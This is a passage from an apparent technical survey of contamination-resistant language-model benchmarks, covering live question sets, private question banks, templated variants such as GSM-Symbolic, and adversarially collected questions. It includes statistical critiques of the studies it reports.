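| SWE-rebench | Monthly until early 2026, then in larger batches | They stay, with a warning for models released later |
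| MathArena | After each competition | They stay, with a warning for models released later |
| ArxivRoll | A whole new test every six months | The builders publish them and stop using them |

LiveBench also holds back new questions for a month, so part of the test is always private. Its first two updates were slower than its rule of a sixth per month implies. The first added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, an average of about 11% of the 1,000-question test per update. *Position* (2026) still gives the same rule, and counts 21 datasets in seven categories, compared with 18 tasks in six categories in the original paper.

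Replacing the easiest tasks keeps a test difficult, but it lowers the scores of models that haven't changed. If a sixth of the test is replaced, and a model gets 90% on the old part and 50% on the new part, its overall score falls by 6.7 points. Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores are comparable within a release. Comparing scores from different releases requires linking, which a later section covers.

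### Separating exposure from difficulty

Several models did much worse on LiveCodeBench problems published after their training cutoffs. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month of its release. GPT-4o's score fell on problems published after its cutoff in November 2023. Codestral, a coding model from the company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems published before February 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

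Either exposure to the older problems or harder new ones could cause such a drop. To find out which, researchers can look at how a second model, with an earlier cutoff, did on the same months. If A is the suspected model and B had seen neither set of problems, then

estimated inflation = (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score)

Suppose A falls from 60% to 45% while B falls from 50% to 44%. B's 6-point drop measures how much harder the new problems are, because it can't come from exposure. Exposure would then account for the other 9 points of A's 15-point drop.

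GPT-4 Turbo can serve as B because its cutoff was April 2023, before the first problem in the collection. Its scores and those of Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models stayed roughly level from month to month, so LeetCode's problems had not suddenly become harder. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores were also fairly steady on AtCoder problems from the same months. Exposure to old LeetCode problems is therefore the best explanation for a fall as large as DeepSeek's. Smaller changes from one month to the next are weak evidence, because the collection has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, which gives a standard error of about 12 points for a model that solves half of them.

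A training cutoff shows only what a model could have seen. The Claude 3 models had a cutoff of August 2023, so they could have trained on the problems from May to August, but their scores didn't drop on later problems.

The comparison also assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same amount. Among the image classifiers described in the last section, the stronger models lost less on the harder images, so B should be about as capable as A for the comparison to be fair. White and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence, from a 2024 study of Codeforces, another contest website. For problems published before the cutoff, a model's success was closely related to how often the problem appeared on GitHub. Memorising would produce this pattern, but people may also post easy problems more often, which would produce it too.

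SWE-rebench similarly compares tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April. The four models released before 2025 all scored higher on the later tasks, by 0.5 to 3.0 points. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, fell from 31.1% to 26.7%. Exposure to the January tasks would produce this pattern, but the published percentages imply only 117 tasks in the first period and 105 in the second. The standard error of GPT-4.1's change is about 6 points, so the fall could easily be chance.

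Badertdinov and colleagues also compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on the tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new tasks, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%. The researchers suggest that exposure may have inflated some of the older scores, but the comparison includes no model that is sure to be unexposed, because all seven came out after SWE-bench was public. The new tasks also come from different projects, and the researchers acknowledge that their automatic checks let through some unclear or impossible tasks. The order of the models hardly changed. It was the same on both tests for 19 of the 21 pairs, a Kendall's tau of 0.81, and the models in each of the other two pairs scored within a point of each other on the new tasks.

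Balunovic and colleagues used the results of the thousands of students who sit AIME every year to check whether one year's problems were harder than another's. If the top 10% of students scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. On HMMT, a less famous competition, the differences were much smaller, perhaps because fewer copies of its problems were in the training data.

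This check works even when every model has seen the old questions, but only if difficulty changes in the same way for people and models. All the models answered the same 30 problems from each year, so if the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, many models' scores would appear inflated at once.

ArxivRoll does not separate the two causes. Liang and colleagues measure overestimation with a "rugged score", which for a public test and a new test in the same field is

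2 × (public score − new score) / (public score + new score)

A model with 80% on the public test and 30% on the new one gets a rugged score of 0.91. It would get the same score if it had never seen the public questions but was bad at putting shuffled sentences in order. Some Qwen and Phi models scored above 1, which Liang and colleagues describe as more than 100% overestimation. A better comparison would use the same three kinds of question on papers from before the cutoff.

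Some of the new scores are also implausibly low. Guessing would get about 25% on the sentence-ordering questions, and Qwen3-8B got 27.5% to 31.3% across eight fields, but the larger Qwen3-14B got only 4.7% to 6.3%. The researchers limited each answer to 50 tokens, so models that reason at length before answering may have reached the limit before giving one. Any resulting low scores would be scoring error, c, but the rugged score counts them as overestimation.

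### How long a new question stays new

A question is certain to be new only for models that already exist when it appears. In MathArena's main results, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 led with averages of 90% to 91% on four competitions held between February and May 2025. All three models came out after the competitions, so their training data could have included the problems. MathArena flags such results, but a reader who wanted a comparison without this risk would have to wait for the next competition.

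Balunovic and colleagues run existing models within hours or days of a competition. Training on new data normally takes much longer, though a company could in theory update its model in that time. Agents can also find an answer online during the test, since the fix for an old GitHub problem is usually public. SWE-rebench therefore turned off web search in every agent that had a setting for it, and checked the runs of Junie, a coding agent that had none, by hand.

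Using only the newest questions also makes a test small. In its report on the leaderboard for January 2026, AI-Radar (2026), a technology news site, gives results on 48 tasks. The leaderboard for February had 57 tasks, and the same models did far better on it:

| Model | January | February | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
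| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |

The February tasks may have been easier. The maintainers had also removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped the worked examples and supplied some function names. Exposure to the tasks can't explain GPT-5.2's rise, because the model came out in December 2025, before either set. Even when the model and method stay the same, the 95% margin of error on a change in score between two tests this small is about 19 points. The models' order changed less than their scores did, with only two of the 15 pairs swapping places.

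The maintainers have since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. At a score of 60%, this lowers the standard error from 6.5 points with 57 tasks to 4.7 with 110, but the oldest tasks are more than two months old when the results appear. In June 2026, Andriushchenko published 860 of the leaderboard's tasks, sorted by month, in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (2026). Anyone can now rerun the test on these tasks or train a model on them.

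MathArena's error bars make its small tests look more precise than they are. GPT-5's average of 91.25% has a published margin of 2.4 points, calculated by treating the model's four answers to each of 130 problems as 520 independent results. That is appropriate for a reader interested only in those 130 problems. But if the model's four answers to a problem nearly always agree, the margin for other competition problems of the same kind could be as wide as 4.9 points.

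Running every model on every new set of questions is expensive, so maintainers stop testing some models. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard for February 2026, 63 of the 97 entries have no score. LiveBench keeps 40 to 50 models, and MathArena drops a model when the same company releases a strictly better one. This saves money but removes the older models that researchers need to separate the effect of having seen the questions from the effect of their difficulty. Testing two or three older models on every new version would be enough for a rough check.

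### Familiar problems and changing topics

A new question can closely resemble an old one. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems and found similar ones for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these problems were easy, and the researchers concluded that the overlap didn't affect the overall results. A weak model could still have gained several points from it, though a strong one would probably have solved the problems anyway.

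New questions also don't remove the advantage of training on similar tasks. Jain and colleagues note that the training data of StarCoder2, an open coding model, included competition problems, which could help it on new contests even if it had never seen their questions.

The mix of topics can change too, even if the builders don't intend it. LiveBench's first update added spatial puzzles and coding questions, and its second replaced only mathematics questions. SWE-rebench's 57 tasks for February 2026 came from 46 projects, and the next month's tasks depend on which projects fix suitable problems. A model's score can therefore change because one month's test has more web software and less scientific software than the last.

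A model's score on MathArena can depend heavily on which of its four competitions the questions come from. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0% on BRUMO, run by students at Brown University, and 58.1% on CMIMC, run at Carnegie Mellon. GLM 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 mini on AIME (93.3% to 87.5%) but lower on CMIMC (71.3% to 83.1%). An average over the competitions held so far would put different models ahead at different times of year. Rankings on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC still agree fairly well, with a Spearman's rho above 0.8. MathArena also publishes a score for each competition, so readers can reweight them.

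A source of new questions can also become too easy. People write these competition problems for students, so the problems don't get harder as models improve. Balunovic and colleagues left out the Kangaroo competition because models had already mastered it, and in 2025 they expected the other final-answer competitions to saturate soon, possibly by 2026. They planned to look for harder competitions. Using those would keep the test useful but change what it measures.

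### Drawing each test from a private bank

A private bank of questions doesn't depend on a supply of recent material. Zhang and colleagues built LLMEval-Fair from 78,009 exam questions from Chinese universities, about two thirds from postgraduate entrance exams and the rest from undergraduate finals. Two graduate students checked each question. A language model then expanded the collection to 228,604 questions, for example by turning a multiple-choice question with four options into four fill-in-the-blank questions. In a comparison, the models ranked in the same order on the original and expanded questions.

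Each run uses 1,000 questions, which the system draws in three stages:

- It assigns about 100 questions to each of ten disciplines, such as law, medicine and history.
- Within each discipline, it divides these among question types in proportion to their share of the bank.
- It then draws at random from the subfields of the discipline, again in proportion to their share.

The first stage matters most because medicine makes up 48% of the bank, so a simple random draw would be about half medicine. A hospital or a law firm would want a different mix of subjects.

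GPT-4o gives each answer 0 to 3 points, and the total becomes a score S out of 100. Since different runs have different questions, Zhang and colleagues also report a relative score:

R = 100 × S(model) / S(reference model)

Relative scores are percentages of the score of a reference model, here the top scorer, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, with 93.67. GPT-4o's 82.51 becomes 88.09. If a draw of questions is unusually hard, both models should lose points, and the ratio should change less than either score. This corrects for the hard draw only if the reference model answers the same questions. In the main results, every score is divided by the same 93.67, so the division can't correct for differences between draws and doesn't change the ranking.

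Draws of 1,000 questions may not need much correction. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three draws of 1,000 questions, one of 2,000 and one of 4,000, and the models ranked in the same order each time. Random draws from a large bank therefore give a stable ranking, at least when the models' scores are not too close. A stable ranking doesn't show that the bank represents anything beyond Chinese university exams.

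### Comparing the private bank with public tests

Zhang and colleagues compared LLMEval-Fair's ranking of models with those from two public tests, AGIEval and C-Eval. Its rank correlation (Spearman's rho) was 0.71 with the English part of AGIEval and 0.66 with both AGIEval's Chinese part and C-Eval. The researchers attribute the disagreement to contamination of the public tests.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlations rest on only six models and none is significantly different from zero, so the true relation could be very close or absent. The published correlations also don't match the rankings the paper lists for six models, which give a rho of 0.60 for C-Eval and 0.89 for AGIEval. The published values may come from a different set of models.

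Even a precise correlation would not isolate the effect of contamination, because the tests differ in other ways. LLMEval-Fair has only Chinese questions at university level, nearly all in a fill-in format, and a language model marks the answers. A model that is weak in Chinese or at answering without options would rank lower on it than on an English multiple-choice test, even if no question had leaked.

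The researchers looked for leaks more directly by hiding part of each question and asking models to restore it. They used 1,000 questions from each test and allowed three attempts. The table gives the number of successes:

| Model | AGIEval, English | AGIEval, Chinese | C-Eval | LLMEval-Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 248 | 224 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97 | 153 | 136 | 80 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 66 | 105 | 117 | 76 |
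| o3-mini | 58 | 74 | 45 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 86 | 62 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 77 | 72 | 36 |
| Average | 85 | 124 | 109 | 82 |

The models restored more of the Chinese public questions than of the private ones, which is consistent with some leakage. But they did about equally well on AGIEval's English questions and the private questions, and o3-mini restored more private questions than C-Eval questions. Many successes must therefore come from good guessing or from exam questions that were already online before Zhang and colleagues collected them.

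Zhang and colleagues also argue that the two models C-Eval ranked too highly, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao 1.5 Pro, restored the most text. The table doesn't support this. DeepSeek-V3 restored more C-Eval questions than Doubao did, yet C-Eval ranked it two places lower than LLMEval-Fair did. A convincing test would need public and private questions from the same exams, much as GSM1k has new problems that match those in GSM8K.

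### What secrecy costs

When a question bank is private, only its operator can check the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models all levelled off at scores of about 90, which they interpret as a limit on how much knowledge current models can hold. Wrong answer keys or mistakes by GPT-4o as the judge could produce the same ceiling. People resolved similar doubts about public tests such as GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified by reading the items that models failed.

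Outsiders must also trust the operator to treat every developer alike. Balunovic and colleagues complain that some private tests have given certain organisations access to questions that others couldn't see, and cite FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. If only one developer can study the questions, keeping them secret from the others makes the comparison less fair.

Writing original questions is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract contributors. MathArena used problems that competitions had already paid to write and check, so its experiments cost only about $2,000 in model usage fees.

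Even an honest operator can't keep questions secret from the companies it tests. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers, so every test sends the developer 1,000 questions. LLMEval-Fair's system removes the answers first, but a developer could save the questions and have experts answer them. The large question bank offers less protection than its size suggests, because some disciplines have few questions, such as military science with 1,187. Zhang and colleagues have collected more than 180,000 answers, or about 180 runs. With 100 military questions in each run, the average one would have come up about 15 times, although the system is supposed to prevent reuse. Private tests also saturate, as the last section noted.

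Some builders keep questions secret only until they have used them. Liang and colleagues compare ArxivRoll to a one-time pad, a code that uses each key only once. They write a new test for each round and publish it after the evaluation, so that others can check the questions and repeat the results. Outsiders still have to trust the operator during the evaluation, but they can look for mistakes or favouritism afterwards. This approach requires a source that can supply a complete new test each time.

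Zhang and colleagues have now also published LLMEval-Fair's full question bank. Others can audit the questions, but drawing them at random no longer protects against models having seen them, because a model that has memorised part of the bank will have memorised about the same share of any random draw.

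## Generating variants from templates and rules

A question bank can run out or leak, but a program can write new questions each time someone runs the test. One method turns an existing question into a template and replaces its names and numbers at random. A model can't have memorised an instance that didn't exist during its training, so e, the inflation from exposure, should shrink. The sampling bias b depends on which questions the builders started from.

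### From a question to a template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. One of the questions describes a collection of toys with 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the model must find how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

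An annotator turns this into a template in four steps:

- They replace the numbers with variables: x blocks, y animals, z rings and a total t. In other questions they also replace names, foods or currencies.
- They give each variable a range. Here x, y and z run from 5 to 100, and t from 100 to 500.
- They add conditions that keep the question sensible. Here the answer must lie between 85 and 200. Many templates require one number to divide another, so that the answer is whole.
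- They write the answer as a formula, t − (x + y + z).

The program then draws values and computes the answer. These two draws are invented, but they follow the template's ranges:

| | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| First draw | 40 | 12 | 25 | 167 | 90 |
| Second draw | 73 | 58 | 36 | 315 | 148 |

The program discards any draw that breaks a condition. For example, if the first draw had a total of 120, the answer would be 43, which is too low. The ranges still allow about 100 million combinations, so two runs of the test will almost never share an instance of this template.

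Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that each formula gave the original answer and that the original values met the conditions. They also read ten instances of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks matter because a wrong formula makes the answer key wrong for every instance of its template.

### The scores on GSM-Symbolic

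GSM-Symbolic contains 50 instances of each of 100 templates, or 5,000 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided them into 50 tests, each with one instance of every template, and ran 25 models on them. For 22 of the models, the average score over the 50 tests was lower than the score on the original 100 questions. GPT-4o's score hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%), but Phi-3.5-mini's fell from 88.0% to 82.1% and Phi-2's from 53.0% to 41.4%.

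Scores also varied from test to test, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this striking because every test requires the same reasoning steps. They concluded that the models were probably imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names were changed, but fell when the numbers were changed. Memorisation would explain this, because a remembered answer stays right when only the names change. Harder arithmetic would also explain it if the new numbers were larger than the old ones.

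### Why 5,000 instances are not 5,000 questions

A model that can solve one instance of the toy problem can probably solve most of the others, so the design effect applies here as it does to questions about a shared passage. With n questions in total, m instances of each template, and a correlation r between a model's results on instances of the same template,

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

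If r is 0.6, then 5,000 questions from 100 templates are worth 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.6) = 5,000 / 30.4, or about 164 unrelated questions. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 0.6 if all 5,000 were unrelated. More instances barely help, but more templates do:

| Templates | Instances of each | Total questions | Effective sample (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
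| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 156 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 164 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 167 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 781 |

The published results allow a rough estimate of r. If a model's average accuracy is p, its score on tests of 100 unrelated questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/100. When every test uses the same 100 templates, the variance is (1 − r) times as large. The chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 74.6%, and its scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points instead of the 4.4 expected for unrelated questions. This gives an r of about 0.54 and an effective sample of about 180. For Phi-3.5-mini, r is about 0.2 and the effective sample is about 420.

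The same reasoning explains the gaps between the best and worst test scores. Gemma 2 9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The best and worst of 50 normally distributed scores typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, which here is 13.5 points. If the tests had used unrelated questions, the gap would have been about 18 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts re-analysis of the study, also concludes that the variation is unsurprising. A model that reasons the same way every time can still make arithmetic errors on some draws.

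For accuracy on these 100 templates alone, the average over 50 tests is precise to within about a point.

### How many of the drops are significant

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the drops were significant for most of the models they tested for significance, but they treated each model's score on the original questions as exact. That score comes from only 100 questions, so it is also noisy. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of the re-analysis, which allows for this noise.

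ICLR Blogposts found significant changes for four of the 25 models. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and one version of Mistral 7B did worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did better. Two of these changes may be due to clerical errors in the original paper's results table. The table gives Llama 3 8B and its chat version exactly the same average and spread on the variants, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original questions. It also gives the two versions of Gemma 7B identical results on the variants, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals.

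Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided this problem by rerunning 20 of the open models. They fitted a regression that gives each template its own difficulty and estimates how much a model's odds of success change between the original question and its variants. To measure uncertainty, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times. The odds changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, while chance alone would produce about one such result. The base version of Gemma 7B was not among the eight.

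A model's accuracy may have changed even when the difference isn't statistically significant. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and r is 0.6. Even when each original question is compared with its own variants, the 95% margin on the change is about 5 points, so a real drop of 4 points would often not be significant. ICLR Blogposts also compared the scores of seven models from different families together and found weak evidence of a general decline.

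### Larger numbers

The toy template can't produce its own original question, because the original total of 62 is below the minimum of 100 and the original answer of 14 is below the minimum of 85. To estimate how the larger numbers affect accuracy, ICLR Blogposts measured two models' error rates on plain addition and applied them to the template's three arithmetic steps. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three steps right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. For Llama 3 8B, the figures are 98.2% and 99.0%. The larger numbers would therefore lower Phi's accuracy by 4.5 points and Llama's by only 0.8, even if both models set up every calculation correctly.

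Długosz and colleagues found the same shift across the whole dataset. They measured the size of a question's numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms, which gives 5.1 for the original toy question and 7.7 for the second draw. Of the eight models that had changed significantly, four made more mistakes on questions with larger totals. After the researchers allowed for number size, only four of the eight changes were still significant. When models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, number size no longer had a significant effect.

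Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to the originals and argued that models add numbers of this size almost perfectly. Their charts show fewer answers with one or two digits than the originals, and more with three. This shift to larger numbers changes b in the sum for a score, and changes it more for models that are weak at arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic slips shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. A user who needs the right total would still count them as errors, so the importance of the shift depends on the target population.

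A better test of memorisation would draw numbers of the same size as the originals. GSM1k did this for its answers, and some models still scored lower.

### Adding clauses

Templates also let builders change a question's difficulty in a controlled way. In one GSM-Symbolic question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A third version also takes 25% off bills over $10, which makes the answer $18. Across the benchmark, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one added clause and 41.8% with two. OpenAI's o1-preview showed no clear decline, scoring 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% on the same three levels.

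Accuracy dropped most when problems included an added clause that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

| Model | Ordinary variants | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
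| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |

These drops are far too large to be noise, and ICLR Blogposts found them significant for every model. They are harder to interpret, because some of the clauses may be ambiguous. For example, a person who reads that last month's price was different may reasonably wonder which price to use.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, tested this on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 GSM-Symbolic questions. Across all 945 questions, scores dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could affect the answer, and rated only 117 as irrelevant. On those 117, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The result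 was the same when Opus 4.6 judged the clauses instead, although it kept about three times as many.

The experiment included the GPT-4o version that was current for the original study, so progress since 2024 can't explain why that model's drop almost disappeared. Ambiguity is a plausible cause, but the judge was itself a model, GPT-5.5. A clause that confuses it may also confuse the models under test, so the filter may have removed fair questions that models find hard. Human judges would be a better check. With only 117 questions, the experiment could also have missed a real drop of a few points.

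According to the post, these models have saturated the ordinary GSM-Symbolic problems. This fits the earlier finding that templated tests saturate about as much as other tests.

### Questions generated from graphs

A program can also build questions without starting from existing ones. Chen and colleagues describe DyVal, a 2024 method that generates a random graph of values. A small graph might start with a = 3, b = 5 and c = 2, then set d = a + b and e = d × c. The program turns each link into a sentence and adds a question about the final value, which is 16 here. The links never form a loop, so the program can always calculate the values in order.

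The builder sets the difficulty by choosing the number of values and links. Keeping these fixed makes versions closer in difficulty but not equal, since multiplying large numbers is harder than adding small ones. Other tests apply the same idea to random database tables, or to random maps on which the model must find the shortest route through every city.

DyVal's puzzles don't have the bias that comes from taking questions from an exam or website, but people rarely ask a chatbot to trace values through a random graph. A model's DyVal score can therefore be a good estimate of how well it solves such puzzles without showing how well it reasons in general.

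### Programs rewritten without changing what they do

Rules can also disguise an existing item while keeping its answer. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, a NeurIPS paper, applied this to programs in several coding tests. One of these, CRUXEval, gives a model a short Python function and an input and asks for the output. The researchers rewrote the programs in five ways that don't affect the output:

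- They renamed the variables `var1`, `var2` and so on.
- They renamed the variables with random letters.
- They replaced a constant with a calculation, such as 5 with 7 − 2.
- They turned one kind of loop into another.
- They added a condition that is always true, such as "8 > 6 or 8 < 6".

They tested ten models on the results. The last column here combines random names, rewritten constants and changed loops.

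| | Original | Renamed `var1`, `var2`… | Constants rewritten | Three changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 800 | 785 | 455 | 306 or fewer |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65.8% | 63.9% | 46.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 65.5% | 63.6% | 40.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6% | 51.8% | 34.5% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.2% | 51.2% | 35.0% | 36.8% |

The drops from rewriting constants are hard to interpret because the two scores cover different programs. Only 455 of the 800 programs had a constant to rewrite, and the researchers compared the models' scores on these with their original scores on all 800. The 455 may have been harder to begin with. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek V3 would have originally solved all of the other 345 programs and only 40% of the 455, so its 46.7% after the rewriting would be an improvement. That is unlikely, but the published scores are not enough to tell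 how much of the drop came from the rewriting. The comparison for renaming is much fairer, since it covers 98% of the programs. Renaming lowered the scores of seven of the ten models by only 1 to 3 points. The three StarCoder2 models lost more, but they were the only ones not trained to follow instructions.

Guan and colleagues also report dramatic changes in the ranking. On a second test, CodeNet, which asks models to translate programs from Python to Java, the largest of three Qwen models originally did best and the smallest worst. One combination of rewrites reversed their order. Another put the middle model ahead of the largest, 58.9% to 58.2%. However, these percentages imply only 56 programs with five answers each, so the lead was two answers out of 280. Under the combination that reversed the Qwen models, 37 of the 45 pairs among all ten models still kept their original order. DeepSeek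 V3 stayed first under every combination.

The strongest evidence that rewriting helps comes from a model known to have trained on the test questions. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on CRUXEval, which roughly tripled its score on the original programs. The training made almost no difference to its score on the version with random names, rewritten constants and changed loops. Other combinations of changes removed less of the advantage.

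Rewriting can therefore greatly reduce e, but it may increase b, because few programmers write 7 − 2 when they mean 5 or add conditions that are always true. Guan and colleagues ignored how natural the code looks because they wanted to test whether models understand what a program does. A score on ordinary code is more relevant to a company that wants help with ordinary code.

### Puzzles with a generator and a solver

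DRE-Bench, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, uses grids of coloured squares. The model sees a few grids before and after some change, must work out the rule, and then applies it to a new grid. For each of 36 tasks, a person wrote a generator that draws new starting grids and a solver that computes the correct result. Together they produced more than 3,000 puzzles, which the researchers sorted into four levels:

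| Model | Attributes, such as size and count | Movement and symmetry | Sorting and planning | Physical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 58.8% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 8.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 62.8% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

These models are from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The design will stay useful for longer because it lets researchers change one feature of a puzzle at a time. Claude 3.7 solved 95% of the puzzles when objects had to move down but 44% when they had to move right, a difference that a single score for moving objects would have hidden.

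Results also varied widely within a level. o1 solved 93.1% of the rotation puzzles but only 6.7% of the symmetry puzzles, which belong to the same level. Its score for the level therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each type the builders wrote. Having 3,000 puzzles doesn't fix this, because with an r of 0.6 they provide only about as much information as 60 unrelated ones.

Yang and colleagues describe the answers as 100% correct because a program computes them. This assumes that the program has no bugs and that the example grids fit only one sensible rule. If they also fit another, a model could use that rule and be marked wrong.

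### The argument for building every test afresh

*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that synthetic tests should replace fixed ones. It cites evidence that scores on MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply when someone reorders the answer options, rephrases a question or adds a distracting detail. Such changes should not affect a model that understood the material. The paper attributes this fragility to the use of fixed tests when developers train models on much of the web. It recommends generating new questions for each evaluation, so that no model can have seen them. According to the paper, the remaining problems with generated tests can be solved, while those of fixed tests are inherent.

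The evidence from GSM8K is too weak for this argument. Many of the score drops on its variants are not statistically significant, larger numbers in the questions explain some of the others, and the added details that were meant to be irrelevant were not always so. The point about exposure is stronger, since a new instance can't have been in the training data, though it can still come from a familiar template.

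Apple published GSM-Symbolic's templates along with the questions. A developer could generate millions of instances and train a model until it solved every template, without improving it on other problems. Exposure to the templates would then inflate the model's score even though every test question was new. Some researchers already recommend similar training to make models' reasoning more robust; *AbstRaL*, a paper on Apple's research website, lists generating more instances of problems as one way to do this.

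Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a milder version of this. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from 50 templates with one added clause, then tested it on different templates. It improved slightly on problems with one added clause and got worse on those with two. Training on some templates therefore helped this model little with others. The experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on the test's own templates.

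Builders could detect such training by keeping some templates private. If a model did much better on public templates than on private ones of equal difficulty, it had probably been trained on the public ones. The private templates would need the same protection as any private question bank. They would also add to the work of writing templates, which is the most laborious part of the method because each new kind of problem needs its own rules. Generating more instances from a template takes almost no work.

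Some subjects don't suit rules, because a program can check arithmetic, run code or move squares on a grid, but it can't compute whether a legal argument is persuasive or whether advice to a patient is kind. For factual questions, rules mostly change the presentation. Chen and colleagues describe MMLU-CF, which shuffles the answer options and sometimes replaces a wrong one with "None of the other choices". This makes it harder to answer by recalling the position of the correct option, but a model that has memorised the fact will still answer correctly.

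## Collecting questions that defeat current models

People can write questions on subjects where no program can compute the answer. Some test builders ask them for questions that current models get wrong, which keeps a test hard as models improve. This method, called adversarial selection, makes a test's contents depend on the mistakes of the models the builders used.

### Writing against a live model

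Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, present a website where people do this in rounds:

- A writer composes a question and immediately sees the current model's answer.
- If the model is wrong, other people check that the writer's own answer is right.
- The builders keep the questions that pass, some for training and some for a test.
- They train a new model on the enlarged training data, and the next round targets that model.

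Dynabench's first task grew out of *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). As in BBNLI, the model classifies a statement as following from a text, contradicting it or doing neither. One passage described a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model labeled this "neither", although it follows from the passage.

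Writers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people had to agree with the writer's label. If those two disagreed with each other, a third person decided.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Share of statements that fooled it and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
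| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Test questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, writers succeeded 6.9% of the time, so the models had become harder to fool. The work cost about $1.00 per question, compared with $0.50 for SNLI, an ordinary test of the same task.

The models are from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are out of date, but the scores still clearly show the effect of selection. Random guessing would score 33% on each round.

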